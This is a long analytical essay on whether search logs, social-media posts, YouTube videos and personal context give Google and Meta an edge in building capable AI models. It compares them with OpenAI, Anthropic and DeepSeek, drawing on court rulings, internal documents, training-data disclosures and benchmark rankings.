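The best public account of Gemini's training is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta's ruling on remedies of 2 September 2025. Mehta found that AI companies pre-train their models mainly on public web pages. Google takes Gemini's pages from a repository filled by Googlebot, the crawler that copies pages for its search engine. The repository's size is redacted in the public version of the ruling, but a Google document in evidence described Common Crawl as much smaller, with just over three billion pages in its latest release.

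Mehta also found that Google does not pre-train Gemini's base models on click-and-query data (what people type into Search and how they respond to the results). Google had considered doing so but decided that the benefits were not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies do not pre-train on such data either. Mehta did not break down the cost, which could include legal and privacy risks, so the benefit may have been real but too small to justify it.

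The finding covers only base models. Google's Search team uses "Search data" to post-train MAGIT, a version of Gemini that writes AI Overviews, the summaries above many search results. The government never established what this data was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. Mehta concluded that the evidence did not show that Google's larger store of user data made its AI answers better than its rivals'. If anything, he wrote, the evidence suggested the opposite, since the Gemini app had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or on other technical tests.

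This is weaker than a finding that user data makes no difference. The government had to prove its case, and Mehta cited no comparison of Gemini with and without the data. The finding on pre-training also relies on testimony from Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, whose employer was fighting an order to share the data. Google now says on its help page that it trains generative models on people's questions in Search, so its practice may have changed since then.

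### Evidence that search data helps

Internal documents show that Google's researchers took search data more seriously than the ruling suggests. *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), a draft plan dated 26 August, discusses a version of Gemini built only for Search. It lists possible extra pre-training data, including records of search sessions and anonymized queries from Navboost, the system in which Google collects searches and clicks. One commenter on the draft wrote that these queries "could be huge", because another set of queries had raised scores on MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

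That comment is the closest thing to public evidence that search data improves a model's general ability. It does not include the size of the increase or a comparison with the same amount of other text. In addition, MMLU tests knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The plan was to append queries to selected documents. A page about tides might then end with "why are there two high tides a day". Queries might help because the model would see a question next to the text that answers it, much as in an exam. If that is the reason, rivals could instead use a language model to write questions about any page. Meta's experiments with rephrased web pages show that machine-written text can make pre-training much more efficient, though Meta did not compare it with real queries.

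Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted to measure the effect of search data on models. In September 2024 he told colleagues to "push search data as much as we can" and compare models with and without it, according to the notes in Google's *DH Daily Briefing* (2024). Google has not published a result. In May 2025 a government lawyer asked Collins whether Google had gone on to build a model using search data, and he replied, "Not that I'm aware" (Deccan Herald, *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*).

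Other testimony suggests wider use. Durrett (2025), the government's expert, said in *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* that Google "has approved" using query data to build Gemini's base models, though approval doesn't show that Google used it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* relays a report that Google pre-trained the AI Overviews model on search data, whereas Mehta described this use of search data as post-training. The distinction matters because post-training on queries may teach a model little more than how to write a good search summary.

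Google may gain more from using search data to choose which pages to train on. Search Engine Roundtable also quotes an email in which a Google employee said search signals would help the company give more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam when training Gemini. Some of Google's ranking signals come from clicks, so users' choices could influence Gemini even if no click entered its training data. Durrett criticized Google's economic expert for ignoring this possibility.

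Choosing pages well is valuable, but other developers do it without search logs. Durrett described DCLM, an open dataset whose makers kept a tiny fraction of the pages they started with. They narrowed the pages down by applying fixed rules, removing duplicates and training a filter to recognize good text. Nobody has published a test of how much better Google's signals would be.

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that regulators underestimate companies such as Google when they examine one kind of data at a time, because each kind can make the others more valuable. Using clicks to choose which web pages to train a model on would be an example. But Radsch does not measure the combined effect, and she acknowledges that other scholars expect substitutes for private data to limit any one company's dominance.

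Critics also say that Mehta overlooked a public admission. Brennan (2025) writes in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* that a Google executive had discussed how the company's data gives it an edge in training language models. Brennan is an associate director at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The executive is probably Liz Reid, Google's head of search. In an earlier article, *The Elephant in the Room in the Google Search Case*, Brennan (2024) said that Google was proud of the advantage it got from data on maps and sports, two of the examples Reid gave.

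In The Information's *Google Exec Says Data Gives It an Edge in AI Search*, Reid said Google had "really great data beyond the web" on products, maps and sports, and that this would help it build AI-powered search. She did not mention training Gemini or using people's search records, so her remarks do not contradict Mehta's finding. A database of sports results helps a chatbot report last night's score but does little to help it reason.

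### How much more of the web Google sees

Google has access to web pages because of its position in search. Publishers depend on Google for visitors, so they let its crawler in even if they block those of AI companies. They can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and still appear in search results. But according to Mehta's opinion, this setting does not stop Google from training its Search models on those pages or using them in AI Overviews. To prevent that, a publisher has to block Google's crawler altogether. Google considered giving publishers more choice but decided on "no new controls", according to internal slides described by NDTV.

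The August 2024 draft estimates that publishers had withheld 80 billion of 160 billion tokens from Gemini by opting out, and Collins confirmed in court that this was half. However, 160 billion tokens is less than 0.4 percent of Inkling's training set, so it cannot be Google's whole crawl. The draft applies the estimate to a subset that appears in the scanned text as "Indies", possibly a misreading of "Indics", meaning Indian languages. The share withheld from the whole crawl could be very different.

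Matthew Prince, the CEO of Cloudflare, has made the broadest claim about this advantage. Cloudflare protects and delivers many websites, so it can see which crawlers visit them. According to *Google's data access gives it huge AI advantage, says Cloudflare CEO* (Jones, 2026), Prince said in Davos in January 2026 that Google gets more than three times as much data from the web as OpenAI, and that Google will easily win the AI race if the winner is "whoever has access to the most data".

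The number matches one of Cloudflare's samples, from October and November 2025. Google's crawler reached 11.6 percent of the pages in it and OpenAI's GPTBot reached 3.6 percent, a ratio of 3.2, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. Another two-month sample, in Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, showed a much smaller gap. The table gives the number of pages Google's crawler reached for each page a rival's crawler reached. Prince's figures come from The Decoder's *Google gathers triple OpenAI's AI data through its search monopoly*, and the exact ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic in the other sample come from PPC Land.

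| Rival | Prince's figure | Cloudflare's other sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.2 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic | 4.8 | 1.70 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 4.6 | More than 3 |

Google was ahead in both samples, so Prince is right that it leads, but the size of the lead depends heavily on when Cloudflare measured it. Both samples cover only sites that use Cloudflare, and neither shows which pages a company trained on. An AI laboratory can also use Common Crawl, licensed text and pages it collected in earlier years. Prince also has a commercial interest, because he wants AI companies to pay websites for their content and Cloudflare could help run such a market.

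Seeing more pages is also less useful than Prince implies. Microsoft is near the bottom of his ranking, yet it collected 1.2 trillion pages for MAI-Thinking-1 and trained on only a small fraction of their text. Suppose a rival trained a trillion-parameter model on 45 trillion tokens, and Google could train the same model on 3.2 times as much text of the same quality. The scaling law used earlier, with the 2024 constants, predicts that Google's error would be about 0.007 lower, slightly less than the gain from Facebook's posts. If Google had 1.76 times as much text, the difference would be about 0.004.

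Mehta heard some evidence that Google can crawl more sites than its rivals, but very little about how common this is. Reid testified that publishers seldom block other companies while allowing Google. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that the risk of sites opting out of OpenAI's crawler was a "significant worry" (quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument*, 2025). If more publishers block other companies but allow Google, Google's advantage will grow.

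Companies can also pay for access. Brennan described Google's $60 million-a-year agreement with the discussion site Reddit as exclusive, but Radsch notes that Reddit made a similar deal with OpenAI. Mehta found no evidence that Google had an exclusive content agreement with any publisher.

### YouTube

YouTube is harder to replace than a crawl of the Web, because downloading millions of videos takes a lot of storage and bandwidth, and YouTube can block companies that try. Radsch points out that Google has told other companies that training on YouTube's videos breaks its terms of service, although Google can train on them itself.

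Google confirmed to the broadcaster CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on YouTube videos. It said it uses only a subset of the videos and honours its agreements with creators and media companies. CNBC named Gemini and Veo 3, Google's video generator, among the models.

The August 2024 draft suggests that Google limited how its own researchers could use YouTube videos. The writers wanted to look into a large collection of videos that they could use in Search "but not in" Gemini or Vertex, the service through which Google sells AI models to other companies. They did not explain the restriction. It may have come from Google's contracts with the people who make the videos, and Google may have relaxed it since. Still, owning YouTube did not automatically make all of its videos available for training Gemini.

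Google does not appear to have published a comparison of Gemini trained with and without YouTube data. Training on video must help a model generate or interpret video, because the model has to learn how things look and move. It is much less clear whether it also makes a model better at mathematics or planning. A lead in video generation would therefore be weak evidence that YouTube is bringing Google closer to general intelligence.

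### What Gemini looks up when it answers

Gemini can also use information that was not in its training data. In a process called grounding, Google's software adds search results to the prompt. According to Mehta's opinion, Google does this with a system called FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Search but retrieves fewer pages and ranks them less well. FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, which Google trained partly on search logs. People's past searches therefore help Gemini by improving the search results added to its prompts.

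Grounding a model's answers in search results can make them much more accurate. Durrett cited a test of obscure facts on which OpenAI's GPT-4o, without searching, got 38.2 percent right. A model that can find the right page can take the answer from it. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground its answers, but Google declined, although it supplies search results to Meta for this purpose.

Turley testified that click data would help OpenAI build its search system, but said of training the language model itself, "we need no help with that". His testimony supported the government's demand that Google share its data, so he had little reason to understate what the data could do.

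Google's Personal Intelligence feature adds material from a user's email, photos and history to the prompt in the same way. EMARKETER's *Gemini's secret weapon is everything Google already knows about users* describes decades of such data as Google's main advantage in AI. In the article, Robby Stein, a vice-president for Search, says that requests for advice benefit most. According to PPC Land, the feature also shows people which of their data it used.

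Suppose someone asks Gemini when to leave for the airport:

1. The software searches the person's mailbox and finds a booking for a flight at 7.10 p.m.
2. It adds the booking to the prompt, along with the question.
3. The model reads both and works out a departure time.
4. The model's parameters stay exactly as they were, so the next person who uses it gets no benefit from the booking.

Training changes the model's parameters and can improve its answers for everyone, including on problems that nobody has asked about before. Personal context changes only the information available to the model while it answers one person. It can improve the answers that person gets, but it does not make the model more capable. For example, the traveller's flight booking would not help Gemini prove a theorem.

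Personal context is still commercially valuable. A weaker model with the right emails can easily answer a question about someone's own life better than a stronger model without them. Personal context may also keep people using Gemini, which gives Google more usage data. But Google isn't the only company with this advantage, because people can also connect their Gmail accounts to ChatGPT and Claude. Personal context can also become training data, since Google trains on some of the prompts, replies and email excerpts that Gemini's personal features produce.

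### Where Gemini stands

Google does not have the clear lead it should have by now if consumer data were decisive. Mehta found in 2025 that the leading companies kept overtaking one another and that Google's models had no distinct advantage. In May 2026, Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* said Google was at the frontier but was also focused on making models cheap and fast enough for products with billions of users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that only "a few labs" were really at the frontier. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, which left Google third at best.

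Google's strategy could explain part of the gap, since a company that prioritizes speed and cost may not release the most capable model it could build. Even so, the two companies ahead of it started without large stores of consumer data.

Google's huge audience did not quickly make Gemini the most popular chatbot. Google estimated in March 2025 that the Gemini app received about 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. The Gemini figure excludes AI Overviews, which reached 1.5 billion people through Search.

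Brennan makes a stronger argument about money. Even if Google never trains Gemini on search records, its profits from search can pay for exclusive data, computing power and risky projects. Axios reports that Google planned to invest more than $180 billion in 2026, six times as much as in 2022, and that it doesn't have to keep raising money as its rivals do. That spending could well put Google first eventually. But the advantage would come from the profits of a consumer business, and a company that earned as much from oil could buy the same chips and hire the same researchers.

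## Meta and its social networks

Meta is a useful comparison with Google because social networks are its main business and it has no dominant search engine. An average of 3.64 billion people use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger each day, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). If having people's posts were enough to build the most capable AI, Meta should have led from the start.

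### Zuckerberg's claim

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on a call on 1 February 2024 that Facebook and Instagram held hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos, which Meta estimated was more than the Common Crawl dataset (Meta, 2024). Sternlicht (2024), writing in Fortune, took this as a jab at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were training on the public Web.

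Zuckerberg did not explain how Meta had compared pictures with Web pages, and which collection is larger depends on the unit. If Meta had 300 billion images and 30 billion half-minute videos, the images alone would take up 30 petabytes at 100 kilobytes each, about three times the size of Common Crawl's whole archive. But if a second of video is worth 30 tokens of text, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used, and each image counts as one second, the images and videos together would come to 36 trillion tokens, against about 130 trillion for Common Crawl. Zuckerberg's claim also covered only images and video, so it does little to help check estimates of how much text Facebook holds.

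Zuckerberg listed data fourth in his plan for leading in AI, after computing power, open-source software and long-term research. He said that feedback from hundreds of millions of people using Meta's AI products would be "even more important" than the original training data. As evidence, he cited how quickly feedback had improved Meta's short videos and advertising, but those rely on recommendation systems, which have shown no sign of general ability.

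While Meta was giving away its Llama language models, Zuckerberg told investors that this did not reduce the company's main advantages, because it had unique data and built unique products. That makes sense if the data mainly improves the products. If the data had been what made the models good, giving them away would have passed much of its benefit to Meta's competitors.

### Posts in the Llama models

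Meta apparently trained its most successful Llama models without its user data. In the model cards that document Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models, Meta stated that it had not used this data in pre-training or later training. Llama 3 was nevertheless among the best open models of its day.

Meta was using posts to train some of its AI models. Weatherbed reported in September 2024, in *Meta fed its AI on almost everything you’ve posted publicly since 2007*, that people outside the European Union could not opt out of this unless they stopped making their posts public. This is consistent with the model cards, because Meta also makes other generative models, including image generators.

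Meta changed its policy for Llama with Llama 4, in April 2025. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant among the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the same statement. Meta did not say how much of the training data came from its users or what difference their data made.

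Llama 4 was a disappointment. Critics accused Meta of training it on the questions used to test it, which a Meta AI executive denied at the time, according to Fortune (2026). Meta had also entered a special chat version in a popular public ranking instead of the version it released. It previewed but did not release Behemoth, a much larger model that *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes as a teacher for the smaller ones.

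Analysts blame much of the failure on engineering. In July 2025, Jeremie Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, said Meta had designed Behemoth for large-scale pre-training just as progress was shifting to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025) summarizes the interview. It also puts Meta AI's share of chatbot queries at 12 percent and ChatGPT's at 71 percent, although Meta's apps already had billions of users.

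Meta's consumer business may even have slowed its progress towards general AI. SemiAnalysis (2025) argued that Meta and Google had pursued "AI Incrementalism", using AI to improve recommendations and advertising while specialist laboratories concentrated on better general models.

Meta changed Llama 4's design and much else when it added posts, and other laboratories were improving quickly, so it would be wrong to conclude that the posts made the model worse. But they clearly did not make up for those problems.

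### The rebuilding

According to a SemiAnalysis passage reposted in Climateer Invest's *ZuckAI* (2025), Zuckerberg saw Meta's two main shortcomings as talent and computing power, not data.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta's real aim in the deal was to hire Wang and his best staff. It also reports that Meta had recruited at least 14 researchers from rivals by the end of June 2025, mostly from OpenAI, and had offered some people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

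The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods. To measure the improvement, Meta's researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results and calculated how much computation the new methods needed to reach a given level of performance. The new methods needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick. Meta attributed the improvement to the model's architecture, the training procedure and better data selection.

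Llama 4 was also trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, so access to them alone cannot explain the tenfold gain. More careful selection of posts could explain part of the gain, since Meta did not separate the effect of data selection from that of its other changes. For health questions, Meta worked with more than 1,000 outside physicians to prepare training data.

### What Muse Spark trained on

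The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish an outline of their training data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark trained on data from "services like Facebook and Instagram" and on people's conversations with Meta's AI. The model also trained on web pages, licensed collections, material from outside suppliers and text generated by other models.

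The summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, audio, and images and video combined. The form requires only a range, so it does not show whether posts made up half of the data or a thousandth. Meta used the same description for all three types. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the section on public data sources a score of 13 percent for completeness.

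Social media posts may be more useful for training AI to generate images than to reason. Meta (2026) lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the sources for its image generator, Muse Image, and captioned photographs are direct examples of what such a model has to produce. Meta has not published a comparison of any Muse model trained with and without posts.

### How the Muse models compare

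Outside assessments of Muse Spark differed. *Life After Llama* reported that it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from many tests. Kan and colleagues wrote that it trailed two open models released around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They considered this a step backwards from Llama 3, which had led the open models.

Three months later, Meta released an improved version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported major gains in coding and in using computers and other tools. Kan's team tried it before release and judged it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, by then an older Anthropic model. They did not move any of their own work to it.

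Meta released Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full in October 2026. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. But Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests, which covers professional work with long documents, by fully completing 33 percent of the tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

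Meta is more competitive among small, cheap models. In November it released Muse Ember, which scored 36 on the same index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (Mint, *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, 2026). Meta trained Ember with the help of Muse Wonder Full. It estimates that Ember costs $0.14 per task on the index, compared with $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3.

### Who or what gets the credit

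Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares how well Muse Spark 1.3 and the newer Muse Wonder Full apply their training to new kinds of task, an ability that bears directly on general intelligence. Researchers scored both models on the kinds of task Meta had concentrated on in post-training and on tasks it had not targeted. Based on the earlier model's results, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger and stronger pre-trained model that Muse Wonder Full starts from, which it says helps what the model learns in post-training carry over to new problems.

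Meta probably included posts in pre-training, so they could have contributed to the new models' improvement over the original Muse Spark. But the original was also trained on posts, and Meta attributed the improvement to the stronger base model. It trained the new models at Prometheus, a data centre in Ohio that uses about a gigawatt of power.

Kan and colleagues name data as one of Meta's three strengths, along with talent and computing power, but by data they mean recordings of employees at work and training tasks written by engineers. They credit Instagram mainly for its advertising revenue, which pays for chips. They forecast that Meta would have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although Meta needs much of it for recommendations and advertising.

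That is an important advantage of a consumer business, as it is for Google, but it is expensive to use. Meta expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter it spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

Kan's team also thought it very possible that Meta would overtake Google within six months. Meta had not done so on the Artificial Analysis index by late October, but the six months were not yet over.

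### Recording employees at work

By July 2026, Meta had begun recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to help train its models. Kan and colleagues, who admire the programme and whose firm sells industry research, give the fullest account. They report that after staff objected, Meta strengthened the privacy protections and let people pause the recording for 30 minutes. Exame's *A revanche da Meta* (2026) repeats these details from their analysis.

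The obvious use for a recording is to train a model to copy what the employee did. Kan's team argues that recordings are more valuable for creating reinforcement-learning tasks. The process works roughly like this:

1. A recording shows a real piece of work, such as someone planning a trip from emails, messages and websites. Engineers give the model similar materials and tools, and a short request like the one a colleague would make.
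2. The finished files show what a successful result looks like. Software can then check whether the model has produced one.
3. Some work, such as a marketing plan, has no single correct answer. A language model can study thousands of recordings of people doing much the same job and draft a list of marking criteria. A person then reviews the list and decides how much each criterion counts.
4. The model attempts the task many times, and engineers adjust the difficulty.

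Task difficulty matters because the model learns from the differences between good and bad attempts. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that 16 attempts will all fail, which leaves no success to reinforce. The model also learns nothing from a task it always completes.

Experts who invent hard tasks from scratch often make them unrealistic. Kan and colleagues cite a prompt from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, that uses more than 1,000 words to request a travel itinerary. In real life, much of the difficulty is finding those details across emails and websites, and a recording of someone doing the job preserves that search.

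In late May, Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks full time, as part of a reorganization that moved around 7,000 employees to AI teams, according to Mint. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, expects an engineer to produce one good task a week. At that rate, Meta's engineers would write about 150,000 a year, far fewer than the hundreds of billions of images on its networks.

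### Why billions of users were not enough

Meta needed the recordings because its social networks contain very little of this material. An accountant's Facebook page may show her holiday and her opinion of a restaurant, but not how she found a mistake in a company's accounts. Her work is in spreadsheets and emails that belong to her employer. Even if she posts about the mistake, she leaves out most of the steps she took to find it.

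The most useful data records the task itself, as Halevy and colleagues argued for translation. For office work, that means a complete record of a skilled job, including the request, the materials, the steps and a way to tell whether the result was good. Such records are scarce, but Meta has some 67,000 employees who can provide them. According to Kan and colleagues, data companies are trying to get them from banks, law firms and advertising agencies, whereas Meta employs people in all of these fields. However, any large employer, such as a big bank, has this kind of advantage.

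Kan's team also rejects a comparison by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in 2024 called data the fossil fuel of AI. They argue that companies will make more good data if the price is high enough, so the supply is not fixed. If they are right, a large store of old posts gives Meta less protection from competitors than Zuckerberg suggested in 2024.

A model needs broad pre-training before it can attempt office work at all, and users' posts may help with that, so Meta's need for employee recordings doesn't make the posts worthless. The value of the recordings is also unproven, since Meta has not published results showing how much they improved a model. Still, if Meta had already had enough of the right data, it would have had little reason to upset its staff or take 3,000 engineers off other work.

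### European law on public posts

Meta's use of public posts has met the most resistance in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for using personal data, even when the data is public. Meta relies on the basis called "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. Meta must show that it has a lawful purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

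Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2024, at the commission's request, Meta postponed its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model, depending on the case.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with Meta AI. It excluded private messages between friends and family. On 21 May, the Irish commission said that Meta had improved its notices to users, made its objection form easier to use and added measures to remove identifying details. The commission did not try to stop the training, but it required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

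A German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against the plan. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found on a preliminary examination that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. The judges took into account that search engines could already find the posts and that users could make them private or object. They also found that Meta was not combining data from different services in breach of the Digital Markets Act. Meta began training four days after the ruling.

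The right to object is limited. Meta said it would honour objections without asking for reasons, but only people who objected before training began could keep all their old posts out of it. A later objection affects only future training, because a company cannot simply take one person's posts out of a finished model. An objection also does not cover photographs of the person or comments about them that somebody else has made public.

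The Cologne decision came from urgent proceedings, so other courts can still examine the question fully. Mein-MMO reported in early 2026 that consumer groups still regarded training without explicit consent as a serious invasion of privacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object.

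So far, European law has delayed Meta more than it has stopped it. The delay probably had little effect on how capable its models are. If Europeans wrote a tenth of the text on Facebook, their posts would total about 14 trillion tokens, which would lower the error in the earlier scaling-law example by only about 0.002.

### Personal context and the Muse agent

In January 2026, Zuckerberg presented Meta's advantage differently, telling investors that AI was beginning to understand people's history, interests, content and relationships. He said that much of an agent's value came from the unique context it could access, so Meta could offer "a uniquely personal experience". As with Google's Personal Intelligence, such context can improve the answers one person gets without making the model more capable.

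Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can carry out tasks such as shopping, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people had set up accounts. That is roughly one account for every 20 of the approximately 205 million people who used Facebook daily in those countries at the end of 2023. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of Muse's users were active each day, and that Zuckerberg said early engagement was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's 2023 rival to Twitter, when it started.

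Shopping was the most common use of Muse. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports an average of $200 per purchase, while Asianet Newsable says more than a quarter of users averaged over $200, which could mean much less spending overall. Either figure is promising for a new product. But Muse costs far more to run than Meta's other services, and some companies restrict it over security concerns.

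Meta's large audience surely helped Muse spread, and Zuckerberg expects the agent to become more useful as more people and businesses join. It is less clear whether Meta's existing records made Muse better. People used Muse most for shopping, then for organizing their lives, and they connected it to services such as email and calendars. They could connect the same services to a rival agent.

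## OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

Google and Meta had billions of users before they built chatbots. OpenAI (founded in 2015), Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021) and DeepSeek (which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023) started with no search engine, social network or email service. If consumer data were irreplaceable, these three companies should have fallen behind and stayed behind.

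### Who leads in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

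Fable 5.2 also leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second on 17 November. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the index's nine tests, which cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Fable's lead depends on how much computation it may use for each answer. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 one setting below the maximum.

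Google is close behind and was briefly ahead. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model than the one that trailed in late October. The percentage scores below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards.

| Test | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
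|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 (Fable) | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 (Fable) | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6 (Mythos) | 68.1 | 64.8 |

These margins are small and may not last, but two companies that started with no users caught up with Google and stayed level or ahead for years, which counts against the consumer-data argument. In mid-2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace for the industry.

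### Public pages and second-hand books

OpenAI had no users of its own when it built GPT-2, but it could use the votes of Reddit's users to judge the quality of text. According to its 2019 report on the model, OpenAI collected Web pages that people had linked to on Reddit and kept a page only if the post had a score of at least three from other users' votes, which left about eight million pages. The votes were behavioural records of a sort, but Reddit showed them to everyone. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI added a filtered copy of Common Crawl, two collections of books and Wikipedia.

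Anthropic found a substitute for Google's scanned library books. It bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup in a copyright case that authors had brought against the company. Alsup held that this was lawful, but he did not excuse Anthropic for also downloading millions of pirated copies.

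Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calls the leading laboratories' advantage in pre-training data "largely illusory", because the text is a shared resource that any competent team can process. His paper is polemical, and his claim that open models have reached the frontier is too strong for late 2026, but his claim about text is better supported. By his figures, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters, or roughly 15 trillion tokens, the same amount that Meta used for Llama 3.

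The laboratories also buy licences, as OpenAI did with Reddit. Licensing takes money, and so does scanning, but neither takes a large consumer business.

### One training task, step by step

Text gave DeepSeek a model that could write fluently. To make it reason better, the company used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Its January 2025 report on the R1 models describes the method, which works like this for an invented problem:

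1. The software asks the model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It holds the correct answer, 47, but no worked solution.
2. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Some add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answer 53. Others notice that this counts the six multiples of 15 twice, and answer 47.
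3. A short program gives each attempt 1 point for a final answer of 47 and 0 for anything else. Suppose four are right, which makes the average 0.25.
4. The software subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. A right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58.
5. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on each update stops the model from changing too abruptly.
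6. The software moves on to other problems and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The model happens on a way to avoid double counting without being shown how, and training makes it more likely to use that method again. But the score depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 47 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

DeepSeek first tried this on its base model without any human examples of reasoning. On problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps.

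The finished R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He puts the computing cost of the reinforcement learning at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for the base model and an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. The base-model figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and some analysts doubt the costs DeepSeek reported. Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small for a large company, and DeepSeek spent none of the money on consumer data.

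The same procedure works for programming, but not directly for writing a eulogy or a business strategy, because no program can check whether the result is good.

### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the best evidence on how much such training adds. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's record of pre-training error in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both were discussing how laboratories might agree to slow down, but their figures are also evidence about where capability comes from.

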